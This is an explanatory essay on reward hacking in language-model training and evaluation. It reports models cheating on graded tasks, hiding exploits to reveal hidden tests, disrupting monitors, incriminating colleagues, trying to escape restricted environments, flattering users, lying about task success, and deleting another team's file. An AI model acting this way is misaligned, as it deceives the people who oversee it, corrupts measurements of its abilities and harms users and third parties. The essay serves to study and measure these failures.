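| Prompt in training | Honest author cheats | Dishonest author cheats | Chance that a cheat came from the dishonest author |
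|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about cheating | 1% | 50% | 34% |
| Allows it | 60% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Forbids it | 0.1% | 40% | 80% |

A real network doesn't contain two separate authors, and reinforcement learning doesn't apply Bayes' rule. But the calculation leads to a testable prediction. Allowing the exploit should reduce the spread, and forbidding it should increase the spread if the model cheats anyway.

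A rival explanation is that the model learns to look for whatever is grading it. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and defines it as representing the grader and acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards. Such a model should misbehave only where it expects to be graded.

Anthropic's experiment of August 2026 fits this second pattern better. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese report, says that Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which cheating had occurred or seemed possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. Before this training, it did not do so to a comparable degree.

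But according to Astral Codex Ten, the model was no worse than the ordinary version on tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to "go rogue" when someone urged it to. It behaved worse only when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was plainly visible.

The flaws in these environments were real, so the design is less artificial than one in which researchers plant the exploits. However, the environments were selected for these flaws, so the model encountered them much more often than it would in an ordinary training run. Anthropic's review in the spring had found reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration in just over 10% of its environments.

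The two explanations may apply to different models. MacDiarmid and colleagues started from a pretrained model, which has no settled way of behaving as an assistant, and saw bad behaviour even in reply to a plain question about goals. A model with a well-established character may instead learn a separate way of behaving for graded tasks. The available experiments can't show whether this is right, because they differ in the starting model, the exploits and the tests.

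A third possibility is that the model merely memorises the exploits. The team that worked with open models suspected this because it had used only three exploits. One checkpoint still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples after a commenter had deleted all its reasoning, though it could no longer solve the problems. If a model has only learned to insert a fixed piece of code, there is little reason to expect its behaviour to change elsewhere.

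### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing the training prompt so that it asks for the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the demonstrations contain programs that cheat on tests, the prompt tells the model to hard-code the solution. Developers leave that instruction out when they use the model. Models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour in four settings. All four used supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence covers only training on demonstrations.

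MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to rewarded cheating. With a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the unrelated bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder reports that prompts strictly warning against cheating led to far more misalignment than prompts encouraging it. The calculation with two authors predicts this order. The difference is hard to explain if all the misalignment comes from rewarding cheats, since the reward was the same under every prompt.

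One objection is that any unusual prompt might have this effect, whether or not it gives permission. The model could learn to misbehave only when it sees that prompt, and then appear well behaved in tests that leave it out. The warnings partly answer this objection, because they were also present in training and absent from the tests, yet they made the results worse. The model's behavior may still depend on context to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more selective form of the technique that is meant to narrow such triggers.

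The open models didn't reproduce the benefit. The team trained OLMo 7B with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to cheat under all of them, soonest when the prompt asked for it. The model disrupted the monitor and incriminated a colleague most often under the prompts that allowed cheating, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But the rates were low, the error bars were wide, and the experiment used a KL penalty that the team later found was associated with less misalignment. The result fails to confirm the remedy but doesn't show that it is harmful.

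Permission to cheat also doesn't stop the cheating during training, which takes up rewards that should go to honest solutions. In Countdown-Code, a similar instruction reduced later cheating but also somewhat reduced honest solutions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the technique. Developers who can't close every loophole can use it to limit the damage, though they need it less with each loophole they close.

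### Confining what the model learns from cheats

Developers could instead detect cheating during training and penalise it, but a model trained against a detector may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAFT. When a monitor flags a response as cheating, the model still trains on it, but the update changes only a designated set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the developers remove after training.

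Removing the adapter could prevent cheats, including kinds that the monitor couldn't detect. A likely reason is that once the adapter produces cheating, rewarding an undetected cheat changes the other weights little. Permission in the prompt may work similarly, since training changes the weights less when the prompt already accounts for the cheating.

Hu and colleagues published the work on Anthropic's alignment blog on 19 October 2026. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors, and their main finding is about cheating itself. If the wider bad behaviour comes from the same weights, removing those weights should reduce it too. Testing this would require a model in which cheating reliably leads to wider bad behaviour, and the experiments with open models have not yet produced one.

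## What has been seen in released models

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training signal and often deliberately introduced the fault. Developers of commercial models use many signals and publish few details about how they combine them. Outsiders can measure how a finished model behaves, but they usually have to guess which part of its training caused that behavior.

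### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, the company had recognised the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

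OpenAI trains such models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

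An example with invented numbers shows how changing the mix of reward signals can make training increase flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5 points lower overall. With half the weight on thumbs, it scores 0.25 points higher. If the starting model flatters 20% of the time, the formula for the optimal policy at strength 2 gives 8% flattery with the first mixture and 29% with the second. Training switches from reducing flattery to increasing it when the weight on thumbs passes 40%, which a developer who tests each signal separately won't foresee.

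Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably favour flattery more than paid comparisons do. A paid labeller compares two responses and may have instructions to check facts, while a user rates a single response, often on a subject they don't know well, and may want to be told yes.

Before release, offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial and later called that the wrong decision.

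The user trial was very unlikely to catch this fault because it measured usage, side-by-side preferences and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on those ratings. A model trained to please people in the moment will also do well on a test of whether it pleases them in the moment. The expert testers' judgments were less precise, but they didn't depend on the ratings used in training.

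OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and gave no figures. It said that memory made some cases worse, and it didn't report on a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect. The thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't prove it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and this reward model scored answers that mentioned such creatures above similar answers that didn't. The trained model learned to mention them. OpenAI then used that model's answers to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit.

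The reward model's error therefore spread by imitation to models that may never have trained on that reward. Goblins are harmless and easy to notice, which probably helped OpenAI trace them. A slight tendency to agree with users could spread the same way unnoticed. Yang and colleagues suspected that this had happened through the demonstrations used to train open models.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

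METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. It also tested whether the wording of the prompt affected this behavior. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Wording of the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
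| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Some of these differences may be chance, but no wording made cheating rare. One possible reason is that the model doesn't classify its shortcut as cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. Thaman suggests that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

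A year later, one model cheated often enough to spoil a measurement of its abilities. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

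The time horizon then depends on how METR scores such attempts. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, cheating three times and failing three times. If METR counts the cheats as failures, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. If it discards them, four of the remaining seven attempts succeed, or 57%. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

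| Detected cheats count as | What this assumes | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | The model would have failed without cheating | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | The model would have done as well as in its other attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | The model would have succeeded without cheating | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks are reliable |

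None of the assumptions is reliable. The first row may be too low, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved if cheating is quicker. The second row is too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks where it is stuck. Discarding the cheats also left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Any cheat that METR failed to detect counts as a success in all three rows.

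METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Other developers' models have behaved similarly. Rogero reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one METR benchmark. On the web-search test BrowseComp, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was running. Anthropic documented two runs in which the model recovered the answer key and sixteen in which it tried and failed.

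Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Retrieval might be useful to a working programmer, but the score then measures how well a model finds existing fixes and is weak evidence of how well it would solve problems that nobody has fixed yet.

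In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, while being evaluated. METR's investigators judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### Tests designed to catch cheating

METR had to decide case by case whether an attempt was a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this decision by using programming tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. For example, a task might describe a function that computes how many rolls a baker has left, but include a test that requires 83 where the right answer is 73. Since a correct program fails that test, a program that passes must have special-cased the test, altered it or ignored the description. The pass rate therefore measures how often a model cheats.

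This measure is clean, but it relies on an artificial situation. Some programmers would also make the test pass, assuming that the client had changed the requirement and forgotten to update the description. A user would still want to be told about the mismatch, and a model that silently passes the test doesn't mention it.

Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally do, with Claude models as the exception. Cursor found the same, with GPT models as the exception. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests long programming projects, found less reward hacking in more capable models. Capability probably has two opposing effects. A more capable model needs shortcuts less often on a task of a given difficulty, as with GPT-5 on the train puzzles, but it also finds more of them. Results on Thaman's benchmark fit this, since some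 models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

The newest comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers more situations. The AI security company launched it in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It lists 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran every variant five times. The table takes four scores from the tracker and the rest from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

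| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom is far too wide to be chance, but the order near the top means little. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in one run out of five in only one of them.

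Gray Swan uses a broad definition of cheating that, according to Faisal, includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did what the request literally asked but harmed someone else. It didn't fool a checker, as an agent can when a unit test is faulty. Verifiable rewards could teach this behaviour by rewarding only the freed space, but poor judgement could also produce it under any training signal.

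Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Bosnian, reports that Gray Swan sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The clients include developers at both the top and bottom of the table, so the business relationship alone doesn't explain the ranking, but it is still a reason to want a second test.

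The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published CheatBench, a test of how often models cheat, in October 2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest rate, 11%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next with 39%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok models reached 75% to 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test. Cheating was more common in CheatBench, where only Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate below 39%, than in Gray Swan's table, where several models are below 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a rate of 0.8% in Gray Swan's table, came out a month after CheatBench and has no result there.

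One of the researchers behind CheatBench told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes work well against cheating. Similar prompts that METR tried in 2025 had hardly helped. The models, tasks and wording all differ, so the contrast doesn't establish that newer models obey such requests better.

### What a low rate can mean

In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any model it had tested before. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in about 1% of runs on Gray Swan's scenarios. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the newer model, but it may have repaired its checkers, penalised cheating, trained on cleaner demonstrations or told the model in training that exploits were allowed. METR and Gray Swan used different tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a change in the model.

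A low rate might also mean that a model recognises the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model can learn what an honesty test looks like from published tests. METR saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch such behaviour, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, a score of 0.8% is reassuring only alongside evidence from inside the company, such as the model's unedited reasoning and records of its use by staff.

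A weakness of this reasoning is that it treats both high and low rates of cheating as grounds for concern. Observing a model in settings that don't resemble tests can help explain a low rate, because an honest model should stay honest there, while one that has only learned to recognise tests should cheat.

Agents can cheat much more often when they see teammates cheat. Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Agents worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

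Part of this may be reasonable inference, since an accepted cheat is evidence that whoever runs the task permits it, much like a prompt that allows the exploit. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The effect also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

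The model's weights did not change in these experiments, but it cheated rarely or nearly always depending on what was in its context. A cheating rate measured on single agents is therefore a poor guide to how groups of agents behave. The effect of context also makes it harder to identify which training signal caused the cheating, because training makes a model ready to cheat and the setting determines how often it does.

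Rogero describes a study by the research group Transluce of real conversations with coding agents, rather than benchmark runs. The study looked for agents lying about whether a task had succeeded and weakening the processes that review their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of the conversations contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

### How far a model's training can explain its cheating

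NIST, the American standards agency, warns evaluators that the models they test may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training. For most released models, there is no stronger evidence than this that training taught them to reward hack. In Thaman's benchmark, reinforcement learning is associated with higher rates of reward hacking, but models trained with more reinforcement learning also differ in age, size and purpose.

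OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems, ran the closest thing to a direct test on a commercial model. As Rogero summarises it, they gave OpenAI's o3 further training on statements about what users, developers and the grading program prefer, then tested what it did when a human instruction conflicted with the grader. The model favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. This links the behaviour to a stage of training, which no test of a finished model can do. But only a model's developer can run such an experiment, because it requires checkpoints from training.

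Reward hacking can also happen without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites image models that Zech and colleagues trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. The models learned to recognise the hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and they did much worse on scans from elsewhere. Supervised training rewarded this shortcut because the hospital helped to predict the label in the training data.

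### Problems beyond most people's reach

Released models also give some evidence about the imitation ceiling. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems by the research organisation Epoch AI. Each problem has an answer that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

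The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in an answer key makes a checker reject correct answers, so the early scores may have been too low. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 keys had been wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored about 58%, so faulty keys can't explain most of the rise.

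The problems come from many branches of mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve them all. A model that does so is better at these problems than any one person who might have written demonstrations for it. A model could make the same kind of gain, on a much smaller scale, by copying Ann's algebra and Ben's geometry. Solving the problems doesn't show ability beyond what anyone could demonstrate, because whoever wrote each problem needed its answer to make the answer key.

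We also can't tell from the score which signal produced the ability. Verifiable rewards should help most in mathematics with checkable answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that they can raise such scores substantially. But GPT-6 Astra's result may also come from better pretraining, demonstrations from other models or more computation per problem, and OpenAI hasn't published how much it relied on each.

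Gains on practical tasks are smaller and harder to separate from shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety tests agents on real freelance projects. IT Brew reports that the best models now complete about a fifth of them acceptably, up from 2.5% a year earlier. The center's researchers first noticed cheating in this test. For example, an agent might fake a 3D rendering with an image generator, and a client who looked only at the picture would have accepted it.

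## Counts of the human work that remains

Developers adopted comparisons so that people would not have to write answers, and checkers so that people would not have to read them. Published counts of the work partly confirm both savings, but they also include new work, such as building the checkers and finding their errors.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The table gives the size of each training set.

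| Stage | Prompts | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | Write a response, and for 11,295 of them the prompt as well |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Rank four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | None |

Half of the demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about a sentence. The contractors often wrote one instruction with several sample questions and answers, which the researchers turned into several training examples, so there were fewer separate instructions than the number in the table.

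Ranking saved labour because one ranking yields many comparisons. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave between about 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the labellers still had to read at least about 133,000 responses. The larger saving came in the last stage, where the reward model scored responses to 31,144 prompts that nobody had labelled.

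The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each labeller picks the more popular response with the same probability p, two labellers agree p² + (1 − p)² of the time. That gives p ≈ 0.84, so about one label in six goes against what most of the group would choose. These labels are probably mostly on pairs that are hard to judge. A separate group that hadn't taken the screening test agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and tested them on others', the models predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices, not far below the rate at which two people agree.

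A label also reflects the developers' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Different instructions could have reversed some of the rankings even if the labellers' tastes had stayed the same.

### Where the answer keys come from

Verifiable rewards removed most of the need for people to read responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses in training. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 88,000 hours to mark them, or 44 years of full-time work.

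People still wrote the questions, though often for another purpose. Tülu 3's developers trained the model on about 30,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. About half were mathematics problems from GSM8K, which paid writers had written, and MATH, which came from school competitions. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a word limit.

Training sets for programming agents reuse the work of software developers. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 tasks built from real code repositories, and SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that were fixed in open-source projects. The model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and the checker runs the tests that the original developers wrote. Those developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and could ask each other what a vague report meant, so the tests sometimes require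 details that the model has no way to know.

### Models as comparers

Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, replaced human comparisons of harmfulness with a model's. The developers wrote a short list of principles about harmful content. The model criticised and revised its own responses using these principles, then was trained on the revisions. Next it compared pairs of responses using the same principles, and its choices helped to train a reward model. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

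Model judges now do much more of the comparing, as in the rubric grading for MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, nobody had to read the responses, because the larger of the two models' response was always the chosen one.

The text that people still write is shorter and has a wider effect. Forty labellers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but a badly worded principle or rubric affects every response that a model grades with it. This is probably why developers now pay specialists to write rubrics. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a vendor that hires management consultants and professional designers to write a rubric for slide decks or to grade sample decks.

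### The trade in environments

Rubrics are often part of a larger product, the training environment. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. It comes with tasks, each with a prompt and a grader. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, a task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates.

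Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. They found that environments are built by specialised start-ups, AI developers' own teams, and data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human labels. Software companies are natural partners for building copies of their own products. The table gives typical prices.

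| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The interviewees who quoted task prices build or buy environments, and the $300,000 figure comes from one person. The price of a website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. It also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train ChatGPT Agent. A developer can reuse a copy for later models.

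Total spending may be large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, about 40 times the number of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Nobody has published what Anthropic spent. These prices also don't show how much goes to the people who write the tasks.

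Vendors can spread the labour over several customers. ChinaTalk, relying partly on anonymous sources, reports that American data companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, some of it as environments, and that selling a finished product again costs a vendor almost nothing.

Barber and Denain's interviewees complained more about managing experts and checking their work than about finding them. One worried that contractors have a language model write the task. Setting the difficulty also takes work. A task that the model never solves gives no training signal, so buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, a second person may have to solve the task without seeing the solution, to show that it can be solved. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation per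 task, so a $200 task that is broken for lack of checking can waste more than ten times its price.

### Tests that reject right answers

Audits of published test sets show how much human review automated checkers need. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

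Most of the flaws cause the checker to reject correct work. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, where flawed tests should be most common. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

In the experiments with planted faults, rejecting correct answers did little harm because the models learned to write in the accepted format. They can't learn an arbitrary function name that way. If a test requires a name the task doesn't state, honest work gets no reward, and the model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

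OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose developer, Scale AI, described all the tasks as "human-verified". OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated, a researcher made the final decision, and this review classed 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, classed 249 as broken. The engineers chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

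Scale AI then repaired the benchmark with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours deciding what to do about the tasks that agents had flagged, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round. When the engineers changed an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text. The change was kept only if that program passed the hidden tests.

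Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 (66%) of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which people had supposedly verified. That share isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks were broken, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests.

Agents have since audited a training set with less human help. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a review of 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models could conclude that a task's tests rejected correct work only if they produced an alternative fix that failed those tests. They reached that verdict on 1,091 tasks (48%), and models from both companies upheld it on 963 of them. Repair was harder, with only 184 of 588 attempts passing the review.

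### Tests that accept wrong answers

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the opposite error, tests that accept wrong solutions. He used a language model as an attacker, asking it to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem. He then ran the patches and compared the behaviour of each one that passed with that of the developers' fix. An earlier version of the paper, which Zhang cites, found that 25% to 28.5% of audited tasks accept a wrong solution. In the November 2026 revision, some figures are lower and others higher, depending on the attacker.

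| Test set | Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the real fix |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8%, averaged over three runs |
| R2E-Gym, 16 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% to 25% |

The 22.4% would have been 28.6% without the comparison, because on three tasks the supposed exploits were equivalent to the real fix. Even 22.4% may overstate the problem, because only 4 of the 49 tasks had a Claude Sonnet 4 patch that behaved differently in a situation the bug report describes, and differences elsewhere can be harmless. The sample is also small and comes from two projects. For a random sample of this size, a 95% interval around 22.4% would run from about 13% to 36%.

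Rajan also found wrong fixes in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned by imitating attempts that its developers had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the real fix, and 19.4% gave a different result in a case that the bug report describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these fixes detected the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a prepared table. All the reviewers were models, and two of them disagreed on about a fifth of the doubtful cases, so the 6.9% is a rough estimate.

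These checks needed little human labour. The attacks and comparisons on SWE-bench Verified cost only $14.36 in model fees, because a program could run both patches and a person had already written a fix to compare against. Models did much worse when they had to judge without running anything. When Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests rejected the real fix. A model judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. When he kept only tests that passed the real fix and failed the wrong patch, he got a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the same training data.

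Human repair also left gaps in the tests. After the 404 hours of work, Rajan sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 and found wrong patches that passed for 23 of them. Dan and colleagues had mostly corrected instructions and grading files, and they removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing better tests.

### Whether easy checking decides what models learn

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (2025), starts from the observation that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese summary of the essay, lists five conditions for easy checking:

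- There is an objective right and wrong.
- One check takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result closely tracks real quality.
- The reward has a range of values, so that it can rank answers.

Progress in mathematics fits the law well, since the best models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest tier to nearly all of it in fourteen months. Progress has been slower on work that people have to judge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. But office tasks also take longer and depend on more context than mathematics problems, so the difficulty of checking can't explain the whole gap. People also have to judge freelance projects, yet the share that agents complete acceptably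 has risen about eightfold in a year.

An exact checker doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will work well. Arunkumar and colleagues had one for their access-policy task, and reinforcement learning still helped far less than imitation. Wei's law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so it is consistent with some such failures, but that condition also makes it hard to refute. If a model fails on an easily checked task, a defender can always reply that a model will succeed later.

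Easy checking isn't necessary either. Wei's examples of work that takes longer to check than to do include writing an essay, which is slow to fact-check in full, and proposing a scientific hypothesis, which can take years to test. If each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses had needed an hour of expert time, checking them would have taken about 2,650 working years. But a reward model can learn from a few slow judgements and then score many attempts, as it did for the simulated backflip, though this risks over-optimisation.

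Work that people judge differently is a harder case. Most of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where there is no objective answer and labellers disagreed about a quarter of the time. People still preferred the trained model's answers, so it improved by the standard of a particular group of labellers with particular instructions. I expect faster training to widen the gap between that standard and everyone else's.

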